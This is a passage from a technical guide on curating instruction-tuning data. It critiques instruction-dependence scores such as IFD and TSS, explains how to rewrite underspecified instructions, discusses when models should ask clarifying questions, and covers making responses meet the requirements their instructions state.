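Another weakness of IFD is that it averages over tokens. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) measured how much the instruction changed the log-probability of each response token. In a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, between 22% and 28% of tokens barely changed, depending on the scoring model. For example, after "famous scientist" and "Albert", a model gives "Einstein" a high probability whatever the instruction was. If the instruction raised every token's log-probability by only 0.01, the perplexity ratio would be 0.99, and the filter would rank the example among the most valuable even though no token depended much on the instruction. The score is also sensitive to wording. In one request for the average of four numbers, changing "average" to "mean" lowered it sharply.

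Averaging over tokens is a particular problem for format requirements because it can hide their effect. In the worked case of "Summarise this", 30% of responses were bulleted lists. Asking for bullets raises the probability of that format from 0.3 to nearly 1, a gain of 1.2 in log-likelihood. If the gain falls on the first token of a 200-token response, the average changes by only 0.006 and the perplexity ratio by 0.6%, even though the instruction almost entirely determines the format.

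IFD at least takes little compute. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Superfiltering* that IFD scores from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, ranked examples much as scores from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.80 on three datasets. The agreement was weaker at the top of the ranking, which is the part a filter uses. The two models' top 5% of examples overlapped by only 24% to 42%.

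### TSS: would other instructions fit as well?

IFD compares an instruction with no instruction. Kadasi and colleagues compare it with other things that someone might have asked about the same input. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Show a language model the input, but not the response, and have it write $K$ instructions that each call for a different kind of output. The experiments used $K = 4$.
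2. Compute the log-likelihood of the dataset's response under its own instruction.
3. Compute the log-likelihood of the same response under each alternative.
4. Convert the alternatives' log-likelihoods to probabilities, average them, and take the logarithm of the average.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from that of step 2.
6. Keep the highest-scoring share of the dataset, or keep every example and give more weight to high scores in training.

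As a formula, with $I_1, \ldots, I_K$ for the alternatives,

$$\text{TSS} = \log \frac{p(Y \mid I, X)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(Y \mid I_k, X)}$$

The average in the denominator approximates $p(Y \mid X)$, the probability of the response given only the input. TSS is therefore a rough, per-example estimate of the mutual information between instruction and response.

Suppose the input is a news article, the instruction is "State the main news in one sentence", and the response is "The council approved the new bridge on Tuesday." The response has a log-likelihood of −12 under its own instruction. Its log-likelihood is −13 under the alternative instruction "What did the council decide?", and −18, −20 and −22 under three others. The average probability under the four alternatives is almost exactly a quarter of the largest, so its logarithm is about −13 − log 4, or −14.4. The TSS is −12 + 14.4,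 or 2.4.

Now suppose the instruction is "Translate the headline into French" and the response is a French headline, again with a log-probability of −12. None of the alternative instructions specifies French, and under them the response has log-probabilities of −25, −30, −28 and −35. The logarithm of the average probability is −26.3, so the TSS is 14.3.

A response can have a positive score and still fit another instruction equally well. Suppose one alternative also gives the response a log-probability of −12 and the other three make it extremely unlikely. The average probability across the alternatives is then a quarter of the probability under the response's own instruction, so the TSS is log 4, or about 1.4. The score would stay positive even if that one alternative made the response three times as likely as its own instruction does. A low positive score is therefore weak evidence that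 the instruction determines the response. The score needed to rule out a tie depends on $K$; with ten alternatives, the same tie would score 2.3.

Plain TSS also grows with the length of the response. If the log-probability of each of 300 tokens is 0.05 higher under the true instruction than under every alternative, the example scores 15. A one-word answer with a probability of 0.9 under its own instruction and 0.01 under every alternative scores only 4.5, though it depends far more clearly on the instruction.

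A more basic limitation is that TSS holds the response fixed and varies the instruction, whereas an instruction's specificity depends on which other responses it would allow. "Write a story about this photograph" can score very high against "List the objects in this photograph", although it allows countless stories. "Is this invoice overdue? Answer yes or no" allows only two answers, but "no" will score low if one of the alternative instructions is another yes-or-no question.

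Because the alternatives call for different kinds of output, TSS mostly measures whether the instruction identifies the task. "Summarise this" will score well against "Name the people mentioned" and "Translate this into German", even though it doesn't specify a format. Dataset builders who care about format could write alternatives that differ only in format, such as "Summarise this in bullet points". If a bulleted response becomes much more likely under that wording, the original instruction left the format open. No experiment has tested this suggestion.

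### What TSS++ adds

Kadasi and colleagues designed a second version, TSS++, to deal with easy alternatives and unequal lengths. It starts from a larger set of candidate instructions, which can include real ones from similar examples in the dataset. From these it keeps the *hard alternatives*, the few under which the response is likeliest. It also divides each log-likelihood by the number of tokens. Writing $s$ for the result under the true instruction and $s_j$ for the result under hard alternative $j$, the score is

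$$\text{TSS++} = \log\frac{e^{s/\tau}}{e^{s/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}} + \alpha s$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sensitive the score is to differences, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the final term, which rewards responses to which the model assigns high probability.

The table shows the scores for the two news examples, assuming ten tokens in each response, a log-likelihood of −20 without any instruction or input, two hard alternatives and a temperature of 1.

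| Score | "State the main news" | "Translate the headline" |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| IFD (loss ratio) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| TSS | 2.4 | 14.3 |
| TSS++, without the final term | −0.90 | −0.39 |

Perplexity and IFD cannot distinguish the examples, but TSS and TSS++ both rank the translation higher. The first part of TSS++ is at most zero, and a tie with even one alternative lowers that limit to −0.69, so ties are easier to spot than in plain TSS.

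The quantity $s$ in the final term is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so TSS++ mixes dependence on the instruction with how ordinary the response sounds. Kadasi and colleagues added the term because perplexity filters had done well on structured datasets. A high TSS++ score may therefore come from a bland response rather than a specific instruction.

### Does selecting by TSS train better models?

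Kadasi and colleagues tested the scores on Alpaca, Dolly and a subset of Natural Instructions with 20 kinds of task. They trained three small models, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, on each dataset. For each of the nine pairings of model and dataset, they kept 5%, 15%, 45%, 75% or 100% of the data. They compared selection by random choice, perplexity, IFD, TSS and TSS++, plus a weighted variant of each of the last two. They evaluated each model by adding up its percentage scores on four benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA.

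With 5% of the data, the best method beat random choice in eight of the nine pairings, by an average of 0.70 points on the summed benchmark scores, or less than 0.2 points per benchmark. With 15%, it won seven of the nine pairings with an average gain of 1.32 points according to the paper's table, but six with a gain of 1.25 points according to its text.

The most striking result was for Llama on Alpaca, where the weighted form of TSS++ with 45% of the data scored 147.3, 7.9 points above the 139.4 from ordinary training on all the data. Scores improved on all four benchmarks. (The paper's table prints the gain as 3.8, which belongs to a different pairing.) Training on a random 45% scored 141.2, so the choice of examples accounts for at most 6.1 points of the gain, and the rest came with using less data.

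These comparisons make the scores look better than they are, because the "best" method was picked from seven after the results were known. Random choice is one of the seven, so the best method's gain over random choice can never be negative. If all seven were equally good, chance alone would still make one of the other six the winner in six sevenths of the pairings. The table shows this expected share beside the results.

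| | 5% of data | 15% of data | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairings where some method beat random choice | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 7.7 of 9 |
| Pairings where a form of TSS or TSS++ came first | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5.1 of 9 |

Beating random choice in eight pairings is thus about what we would expect if the scores were useless. Chance could also explain the gain of 0.70 points. If seven methods are equally good, the best result exceeds the random-choice result by about 1.35 standard deviations on average, so a run-to-run standard deviation of half a point would produce a gain of about that size.

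The actual variation may be larger. For Llama on Dolly, the best result came from a perplexity filter that kept 100% of the data, yet it was 3.8 points higher than the result of ordinary training on the full dataset. Unless the two runs differed in some other way, that gap is noise, and it is more than five times the average gain at 5%.

The best evidence for TSS is that some form of it came first in eight of the nine pairings at the 5% data size. Four of the seven methods are forms of TSS, so chance would produce a result that good about one time in twenty. But five of those eight wins went to weighted variants, and the paper's description of the set-up suggests these may train on the full dataset with unequal weights. If so, comparing them with a random 5% is unfair. At 15%, forms of TSS won about as often as chance predicts. Across all data sizes, random selection gave the single best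 result in three of the nine pairings.

The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem for someone building an instruction dataset. The four benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, most of which a model acquires in pretraining. They do not check whether a response obeys a word limit or uses the requested format, so better scores need not mean better instruction following. In three of the nine pairings, training on the full dataset left the model with a lower summed score than it had before any instruction tuning. In such cases a smaller dataset can score higher than the full one just because it lowers the model's performance less.

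So TSS is a more relevant measure than perplexity or IFD, but this experiment doesn't show that filtering by it makes models easier to steer. I would use low scores to choose which examples to review, not which to delete.

### Other scores from 2025 and 2026

*QAQ* (Lei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the response helps to predict the instruction, rather than the other way round. Its score is the log-perplexity of the instruction alone minus its log-perplexity given the response. On synthetic programming data, this score had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with IFD, so the two scores pick out different examples.

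Examples with the highest and lowest reverse scores were both poor. Near the bottom, the instruction was "Hi!" and the response was a garbled offer of help with Python. Near the top, the instruction asked how to convert "a gritty sulla matrix" into "a fairly crisp supra array". The response repeated these meaningless terms before giving some generic code, and the repetition made the instruction easy to guess. A model trained on the third quarter of the ranking solved 77.4% of the HumanEval programming problems. The top quarter gave 73.2%, the bottom quarter 72.6% and a random quarter 73.8%. Selecting by IFD gave 72.0%, worse than random. Each figure comes from one run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

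The matrix example also points to a problem with TSS. A response that opens by repeating its instruction is far more likely under that instruction than under any other, so it gets a high score for the repetition. Builders can reduce the problem by removing such openings before computing the score.

Other methods look for ambiguity in a model's behaviour. The simplest is to sample several responses and count how many differ. Richter and Papadakis found that sampled programs disagreed 2.8 times as often when task descriptions were underspecified, although on many flawed tasks all the samples agreed. *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (2025) objects more generally that the number of distinct programs reflects the model's uncertainty about a request but contains no information about what the user wanted, since a model can be unsure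 about a clear request or confident about a vague one.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) measures how widely a model spreads its belief about which object an instruction refers to. In a puzzle task, one participant tells another which piece to place, and the researchers rewrote the instructions at four levels from over-specified to vague. For GPT-4.1, each step towards vagueness lowered accuracy by about 21 percentage points and raised the entropy of its beliefs by 0.31 nats, equivalent to having 36% more equally plausible pieces to choose from. But when the board was made more confusing, accuracy fell sharply while entropy barely changed, so this measure can miss ambiguity that comes from the input.

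A language model can also rate each instruction. *Middo* (2025) uses scales from 0 to 10 for properties such as clarity and completeness. A complete prompt "provides sufficient information and details". Completeness is closer to specificity than any likelihood score is, and rating takes one short query per property. But the ratings mix different properties. In the paper's example, an instruction gets 7 for clarity because it is understandable "but it could be more concise", so the clarity score partly reflects length.

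### A manual check

A builder can learn a good deal by reviewing 100 examples in a spreadsheet, drawn at random but including some from every source in the dataset. With the responses hidden, the builder reads each instruction and input and lists what an acceptable response must do. Bhuiya and colleagues asked their study participants a useful form of this question: "How many conditions must be met to fully answer the instruction correctly?"

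You can then uncover the response and make two comparisons. To test whether the instruction identifies the task, you can think of another reasonable request about the same input and check whether the response would answer that too. To test whether it is specific, you can imagine changing one property of the response that matters to you, such as its length, format or intended reader. If the changed response would still satisfy the instruction but you would reject it, the instruction is missing a requirement, which you can write down.

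When "Summarise this" is paired with a one-paragraph summary, the task is clear because the summary would not answer "Name the people mentioned". The paragraph format goes on the list only if the trained model's users need paragraphs.

A second person can check 20 of the same examples. If the two people disagree about what an instruction requires, they have found an ambiguity that neither might notice alone. At two minutes per example, both checks together take about four hours. If 30 of the 100 instructions lack something that matters, the true share in a large dataset is probably between 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to decide whether the dataset needs rewriting. The list of missing requirements shows where to start.

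## Rewriting unclear instructions and handling requests that stay ambiguous

The manual check produces a list of requirements that the instructions should have stated. Some instructions need rewriting to include them. Others are worth keeping as they are, because users will send equally vague requests and the model needs to be trained on them. For these, dataset writers can work on the response instead.

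Rewriting takes four steps: find what is missing, decide whether it matters, state it, and check that the response still fits.

### What instructions leave open

A list of the usual gaps helps with the first step. In *AmbigNLG*, Niwa and Iso (2024) made one by studying 100 text-generation examples from Super-Natural Instructions, an enlarged successor to Natural Instructions. They found 484 ambiguities, or points that the instructions left open, almost five per example, and sorted them into six types. For each type, they wrote a fill-in-the-blank sentence that someone can complete and add to the instruction.

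| Type | What the instruction leaves open | Sentence to add | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | words to include | "Include ___ in your response." | 38.6% |
| Context | background or situation | "Additional context: ___" | 34.6% |
| Theme | main subject | "Primarily discuss the following theme: ___." | 27.7% |
| Length | number of words | "Answer with ___ words." | 18.5% |
| Planning | order of the content | an outline with numbered blanks | 5.9% |
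| Style | manner of writing | "Write in a ___ style." | 1.6% |

The shares come from a test set of 2,000 examples, of which 72% had at least one gap and 36% had two or more. But Niwa and Iso counted a gap only if filling it brought GPT-4's outputs significantly closer to the dataset's reference response. They measured closeness with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. ROUGE-L is poor at detecting changes of tone, so instructions probably leave style open far more often than the 1.6% figure suggests.

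The six types leave out the output format, the intended reader and what to do in exceptional cases, so a builder should look for these too. In a dataset for agents, the most important addition is the exact object to act on.

### One instruction from start to finish

In one of Niwa and Iso's examples, the instruction is to summarize a news article in one sentence. The article covers a coming strike on Southern, a rail company in south-east England, including the dates, bus operators' offers of vehicles, and a plan for soldiers to drive buses. The dataset's response begins "Dozens of bus and coach companies across England have offered vehicles" and adds that these would replace trains during the strike.

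The instruction limits the summary to one sentence but doesn't specify a theme, so a sentence about the strike dates or the soldiers would also be a fair summary. It also doesn't specify keywords, style or background. An outline would add little to a single sentence.

Whether a gap in an instruction matters depends on who will use the trained model. If the model will write alerts for rail passengers, the theme matters because they would reject a summary about soldiers. The company matters too, because they need to know whose trains have stopped. The instruction can leave the exact length and style open, since nobody would mind whether the sentence had 22 words or 28, and any plain style will do.

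One option is to state the missing requirement in the instruction. Niwa and Iso's version adds that the summary should mainly discuss alternative transport during a train drivers' strike. This supplies the missing detail, but a passenger is unlikely to phrase it that way. A more natural version is "Summarise this article in one sentence for rail passengers. Say how they can travel during the strike, name the train company, and use only facts from the article." Someone who knew roughly what the article was about could have written this without seeing the response, which is a useful test of whether an added requirement is realistic.

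The builder should then check that the response still fits the instruction. The response is one sentence, covers replacement transport and names Southern, but its claim that dozens of companies have offered vehicles breaks the new requirement about facts. The article only quotes an industry spokeswoman as saying that "quite a few members" had responded. The builder should delete "Dozens of", because keeping it would train the model to add an unsupported number right after an instruction forbidding it.

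### How much closer the outputs came

Niwa and Iso tested the effect of filling gaps in instructions. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 that could see the instruction, the input and the reference completed most of the templates, and simple rules supplied the keywords and lengths. Four models then responded to the instructions with and without the additions. The additions raised ROUGE-L by 6.8 to 15.0 points, depending on the model, while a generic addition, such as a reminder to include the main points, raised it by only 0.1 to 1.5. They did not train a model on the improved instructions, so this is evidence about prompts rather than training data.

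The gains are also partly circular. The additions came from the reference, and Niwa and Iso kept only those that had already made GPT-4's outputs more like it. The keyword rule could copy up to four phrases from the reference, which could make up as much as 40% of its words. A model that repeats those words will score higher on ROUGE-L almost automatically.

A smaller test came closer to ordinary use. GPT-3.5 proposed additions for 100 examples, and people chose the ones that seemed most likely to lead to the reference output. ROUGE-L rose from 0.165 to 0.217, or 5.2 points. The people choosing knew what output they wanted, as a user picking from a list of suggestions would, so this smaller gain is a better guide to what clarification can achieve.

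The models were much worse at finding the gaps by themselves. Without worked examples, Llama 2 reported 98% of the gaps that Niwa and Iso had recorded, but it also reported a gap in 98% of the cases where they had recorded none. With eight examples, the two rates fell to 14% and 13%. Its accuracy rose from 22% to 71%, mainly because most possible gaps were absent and it now reported few. For all four models, with or without examples, the difference between the rates never exceeded 4.3 percentage points, so they barely distinguished cases with gaps from cases without them. These are old models, and the task was partly unfair because whether something counted as a gap depended on a reference they were not given. Still, anyone planning to use a model to find gaps should first compare its answers with a hand-checked sample.

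### Which parts of an instruction help

*Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the earliest controlled evidence. The researchers created the Natural Instructions dataset by splitting guidelines written for paid annotators into parts, such as a definition, things to avoid, and examples of good and bad answers. They then trained BART-base, a 140-million-parameter model, on 49 tasks and tested it on 12 others, using different parts of the instructions each time. The table shows some of the ROUGE-L scores.

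| Parts of the instruction | All 12 tasks | Classification | Writing questions | Small edits to a text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence command | 20 | 7 | 27 | 34 |
| Command and definition | 30 | 50 | 35 | 36 |
| Command and things to avoid | 25 | 4 | 33 | 58 |
| Command and good examples | 23 | 14 | 53 | 17 |
| Command, definition and good examples | 33 | 56 | 51 | 37 |
| Everything | 32 | 52 | 46 | 35 |

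The most useful part of the instruction depended on the task. Definitions helped with classification because they can state what the labels mean. A few examples helped with writing questions by showing what a good question looks like, but examples seem to have misled the model about small edits, where the list of things to avoid helped most. Each category had only two test tasks, though, so one unusual task could account for a large difference.

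The full instruction worked slightly worse than the command, definition and good examples alone. The examples of bad answers seem to have been the problem, since removing them raised the average score from 32 to 35. A small model may copy a bad example instead of avoiding it.

Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 757 training tasks from Super-Natural Instructions. They annotated the parts of every task definition, removed one kind of content at a time, and retrained three models of up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, removing the whole definition lowered ROUGE-L on unseen tasks from 53.6 to 44.3. Removing only the names and meanings of the labels lowered it about as much, to 43.9. Removing every description of the input lowered it only to 51.6, and one of the smaller models improved.

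That makes sense if an instruction is useful because of the responses it rules out. The model had the input and two worked examples of each task, but only the instruction specified which labels it could use. When a task's labels did not appear in training, leaving out the list of labels lowered the score by an average of 15.9 points. When the labels were familiar, leaving out the list made no difference, but leaving out their definitions lowered the score by 13.2 points. "Yes" and "no" can mean different things in different tasks, and the definition specifies which meaning applies.

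Secondary details about the input and output made up 44% of the text. Removing them did not clearly harm the two smaller models' performance, but it lowered the largest model's score by 1.5 points. Larger models may make better use of details, although Yin and colleagues' largest model is small by current standards. These results are therefore better evidence about which information to prioritize than about how much detail to include.

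Other projects revise the instructions in existing datasets but change too much at once to show which revisions helped. NLP News describes Evol-Instruct, in which ChatGPT rewrote Alpaca's instructions to make them more complex or specialised and then wrote new responses. After three rounds, the dataset had 250,000 examples. If a model trained on it does better than one trained on Alpaca, the cause could be the instructions, the responses or the number of examples.

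### Instructions that refer to something missing

Some instructions are impossible to follow because they refer to material that isn't included. One instruction in Alpaca is to summarize an article in 200 words, but the example contains only a link to the BBC's website. The OpenAI model that wrote Alpaca's responses invented a summary about protests in Belarus. Another instruction is to name a shape, with "<Picture Attached>" as the input and "Triangle" as the response.

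Volunteers later corrected many of these examples. The *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned* lists ten kinds of defect, including empty responses, several examples run together, and wrong answers to an estimated 80% of the maths problems. The list also includes requests for physical or on-screen actions, such as "Increase the font size to 12 points," which has the response "The font size has been increased to 12 points." The volunteers tried to clarify or rewrite nonsensical instructions, but left slightly unclear ones alone if a reader could work out the meaning.

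An invented answer is easy to miss because it often reads well. A reviewer who looks only at the responses would probably approve the Belarus summary, even though the example trains the model to respond as if it had read the page.

In *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2024) grouped errors in three instruction datasets into six types: incorrect outputs, factual and mathematical errors, noise, underspecified inputs, formatting errors, and requests for something a text-only model cannot handle, such as an image. Of the 146 faulty Alpaca examples they identified, 77 contained noise, 29 needed an image, a web page or something similar, and 13 had underspecified inputs. The sample came from examples that the volunteers had already changed or removed, so these numbers do not show how common each error is in the whole dataset.

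One underspecified example asks for a tweet about an article on an animal rescue in Thailand, but the input contains only the words "The article". The response announces the rescue of 63 bears. Another example asks the model to sort ten fruits into three categories without naming the categories, and the response groups them with no apparent logic. Weber-Genzel and colleagues argue that a model should ask for the missing information in such cases, so training it to invent that information is an error even when the result is plausible.

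It is less clear how much damage these examples do. In a preliminary experiment, Weber-Genzel and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 6,985 examples, about 8% of them faulty, and another on a corrected version. The first scored 35.7 on unseen tasks and the second 35.9. Almost all the errors were faulty responses, not incomplete instructions, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of links and missing articles. The researchers also tested T0, an earlier model whose training data had always paired one particular question template with an empty response. When they used that template, T0 always returned an empty response. Scattered errors may have little overall effect, but a model can learn a mistake that follows the same wording every time. It could easily learn one from repeated examples of "Summarise this article" with no article attached.

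A builder can easily find many of these examples by searching for web addresses, for words such as "attached", and for phrases such as "this article" or "the following" where the input is empty or very short. The best repair for most of them is to add the missing text and write a new response based on it. In a few, the builder can leave the instruction alone and change the response to "I can't see the article. Could you paste the text here?" Users do forget attachments, so the model needs some training examples like this. The builder can delete the rest.

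### Four ways to respond to an ambiguous request

Users will still send unclear requests, however carefully a builder edits the dataset. In 2022, OpenAI told the people preparing data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to do their best to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. Skipping these prompts keeps poor guesses out of the dataset but leaves the model with few examples of how to handle very unclear requests.

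A builder who keeps these requests can choose from at least four kinds of response. The table shows an example of each for the question "What is the capital of Georgia?"

| Response | Example | When it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | "Do you mean the country or the US state?" | a wrong guess would be costly, or the input is missing |
| State an assumption and answer | "Assuming you mean the country, it's Tbilisi." | one reading is much likelier, and the user can easily correct it |
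| Cover several readings | "Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the US state." | there are few readings, and each has a short answer |
| Answer silently | "Tbilisi." | users would hardly care about the difference |

For this question, I would cover both readings, because that takes only a few extra words and the user doesn't have to answer a follow-up question. For "Write an essay about Georgia", it would be better to ask whether the user means the country or the state, since writing a 2,000-word essay on each would waste everyone's time.

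A simple calculation can help with the choice between asking and answering. Let $p$ be the probability of the likeliest reading, $W$ the cost to the user of an answer to the wrong one, and $Q$ the cost of having to reply to a question. If the reply would settle the matter, asking is better when

$$(1-p)\,W > Q$$

Suppose an agent is 95% sure which branch to delete, restoring a wrongly deleted branch would take an hour, and answering a question takes the user a minute. Guessing would waste three minutes on average, so the agent should ask. Suppose instead that 70% of users who type "Summarise this" want a paragraph, and the others need 15 seconds to request bullet points. Guessing would waste 4.5 seconds on average, which is less than the time it takes to answer a question, so the model should write the paragraph. Stating an assumption reduces the time lost to a wrong guess because the user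 notices the mistake sooner, but it helps less when an agent has already deleted the branch.

Nobody will know these numbers exactly, but even rough estimates can inform a written rule for annotators. Without a rule, some annotators will ask for clarification and others will guess, and the model will learn the mixture, just as it learned the split between paragraphs and bullets.

### Training models to ask

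Many developers follow instruction tuning with preference training, in which annotators compare possible responses to the same request and the model is trained to make the preferred ones more likely. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this teaches models to guess. Annotators normally see only the next response, so a guess looks more complete than a clarifying question, and it will seem correct to an annotator who interprets the request the same way. Suppose 70% of annotators, and the same share of users, take the question about Georgia to mean the country. "Tbilisi" can then win a majority vote even though it would be wrong for the other 30% of users.

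Zhang and colleagues therefore judged a clarifying question by the answer the model gave after the user replied. They used short factual questions that several people had answered, and treated each distinct answer as coming from a simulated user who read the question in a particular way. For each question, a model wrote six clarifying questions and, in one version of the method, a direct answer. Each simulated user replied to the clarifying questions, and the model then gave its final answers. The preferred response was the one that gave the most users the answer they expected. Ties went to the direct answer, so a clarifying question was preferred only if it improved the result.

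The table shows F1 scores for Llama 3 8B on 1,960 test questions. F1 measures how well the model's answers match the full set of expected answers.

| Training | Average model turns | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 1 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, instruction tuning only | 2 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, with preference training | 2 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
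| Chooses, instruction tuning only | 1.40 | 35.3 | 23.5 | 28.2 |
| Chooses, with preference training | 1.57 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The results appear to favor always asking, but they probably overstate the gains. Asking helped just as much on clear questions, which had only one expected answer and so nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general, but hints could also explain it. GPT-4 played the user and could see the expected answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow down the possibilities without naming it. A real user who wants to know something cannot give hints about the answer. The comparison between the two always-asking models is fairer because both had the same simulated user.

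Learning when to ask was harder. After preference training, the Llama 2 version agreed with people about whether a question was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice with the same proportion of direct answers. It did somewhat better at recognising when a direct answer would be correct and sufficient, at 61.9% against 55.4% for random choice. The model seems to have learned more about its own chances of answering correctly than about ambiguity.

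The experiment does not settle whether annotators' preferences cause guessing. Zhang and colleagues also trained models with an existing reward model, a program trained on 3.8 million ordinary preferences. The reward model ranked clarifying questions less usefully than their own method did, but the test only compared questions with other questions. Confirming their suspicion would require showing annotators a clarifying question and a guess side by side.

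Training can also make a model ask too many clarifying questions. The simplest cause is a dataset that pairs every unclear request with a question and has no similar requests paired with an answer. The model can then lower its loss by asking whenever a request resembles those examples. Rewarding questions without penalizing needless ones has the same effect.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) compares training methods on a task in which a model has to work out which candidate a description refers to. A model trained with one method asked questions but chose correctly 78.2% of the time, slightly less often than a model that never asked (79.2%), and it earned a lower reward because the task penalized questions. When two questions were necessary, a model trained with supervised fine-tuning asked exactly two before answering in 89.1% of cases, compared with 64.7% for ArCHer, a reinforcement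 learning method. When three were necessary, the figures were 66.7% and 34.2%. So ordinary instruction tuning can teach a model when to stop asking, at least in a narrow task where the right number of questions is known.

Models can also ask too few questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training improved models' recovery of what users had left out by 37.6 to 57.7 percentage points on the study's measure. But when the models could decide when to stop asking, they asked too little and missed information that a fixed number of questions would have uncovered.

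Counting how often a model asks questions is therefore a poor test of such training. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of office-task sessions and succeeded in 3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% and succeeded in 11%. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that asking less is better. A more informative measure, from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), is the share of ambiguous requests that lead to a question minus the share of clear requests that do. A model that always asks or never asks scores zero.

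That study also separates the decision to ask from the quality of the question. Removing a reward for asking at the right time made the model ask much less often about ambiguous requests. Removing a reward for useful questions had little effect on when it asked but made its final answers worse. The model sometimes just restated the request, or asked a question and then wrote the user's reply itself. A clarifying response in an instruction dataset should therefore end with the question, and the user's reply should be in a separate user turn.

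One can build such examples by removing a detail from a complete request, as *When and What to Ask* (2026) does with mathematical and medical questions. The builder then knows what is missing and can check whether the model's question would recover it. Someone still has to read the shortened request, because a deletion sometimes leaves a different request that is clear on its own. If the shortened request does need clarification, its response can ask for the missing detail, while the complete version gets a direct answer. The two requests differ only in that detail, so the model has to attend to it to decide whether to ask.

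## Making responses meet the requirements their instructions state

Rewriting an instruction can leave it paired with a response that no longer follows it. If a dataset builder adds a 50-word limit but keeps a 200-word response, the example trains the model to exceed the limit.

How much harm responses do by breaking a stated length limit depends on how long responses are when the instruction doesn't mention length. Suppose 60% of them are under 50 words in that case, and 60% are also under 50 words when the instruction sets that limit. The model can then reach the lowest loss by ignoring the limit, even if it understood such limits before. A broken requirement can therefore be worse than a missing one. A vague instruction teaches the model a default that users can still override by asking for something else, whereas broken requirements train the model to ignore such requests. But if 90%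 of the responses met the limit, the model would still learn that it matters, so a few broken requirements needn't ruin a dataset.

### How often strong models break requirements

Most dataset builders get their responses from a strong model, and strong models often fail to meet requirements. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), which introduced IFBench, tested five models on prompts with up to five verifiable requirements. The share of responses that met every requirement ranged from 6% for Llama 3 8B to 26% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the five, scored 21%. Of the fully correct responses, 54% answered prompts with one requirement and 2% answered prompts with five.

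*RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found similar rates among models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On prompts with five requirements, the models met all five 13.5% to 25% of the time. Nearly all the failures involved requirements that a program can check, such as length and keywords. The models met all of these in at most 25.5% of cases, but met all the requirements that need judgement, such as tone, in 79% to 96%. Some of the gap exists because models are bad at counting their own words. The rest may be due to leniency by GPT-4o, which graded the requirements that need judgement.

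Newer models do better. GPT-5 passed nearly all of IFEval's prompts in tests by Dong and colleagues, but each prompt has at most three requirements. Longer lists are harder to satisfy in full. A model that meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all the requirements in a list of five 59% of the time and in a list of ten 35% of the time.

One broken rule can make the rest of an agent's work worthless. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), when the model had no explicit training in following instructions, over half of its coding tasks in reinforcement learning earned no reward. In those tasks, the model broke a rule in its system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions, before its code was evaluated.

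### Two ways to produce a matching pair

A dataset builder can make an instruction and its response match by changing either one. Both approaches could apply, for example, to the instruction "Give me some tips for keeping houseplants alive" paired with a three-sentence response about overwatering, sunlight and checking the soil.

The first procedure adds requirements and then has a strong model write a new response. It goes back to Evol-Instruct, in which ChatGPT rewrote the instructions and answered them. Conifer, Sun and colleagues' 2024 dataset, applies the idea to requirements in particular, and GPT-4 wrote its instructions, requirements and responses. For the houseplants, a model might add that the answer should have three bullet points and fewer than 40 words, and should not contain the word "water". If it then writes a response that ends "If in doubt, water less", it has broken the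 last requirement, and somebody has to notice and get another response.

The second procedure, constraint back-translation, leaves the response alone and adds requirements that it already meets. Qi and colleagues named it after a technique in machine translation, where researchers create training pairs by translating real text back into the source language. For the houseplants, a script counts 34 words and proposes a range of 25 to 45. A model notices that the response has three sentences and starts with the most common mistake. It also proposes that the response should name a species, but a second check finds no species in it and deletes that requirement. (Inoculation prompts, which ask for an unwanted behaviour that the response contains, also fit the instruction to the response, but for a different purpose.)

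| | Instruction | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | Give me some tips for keeping houseplants alive. | Most houseplants die from too much water, not too little. Push a finger into the soil and water only if it feels dry. Keep the pot near a window, but out of direct sun. |
| Requirements added, new response | Give me three tips for keeping houseplants alive, as bullet points, in under 40 words. Don't use the word "water". | • Before each drink, push a finger into the soil. • Keep the pot near a window, out of direct sun. • If in doubt, wait a few days. |
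| Constraint back-translation | Give me some tips for keeping houseplants alive. Use three sentences and 25 to 45 words, and start with the most common mistake. | (unchanged) |

The new bullet points meet every requirement but no longer include the warning that overwatering is the main danger. Back-translation avoids that kind of loss but also preserves any mistakes in the original response.

### How Qi and colleagues built CRAB

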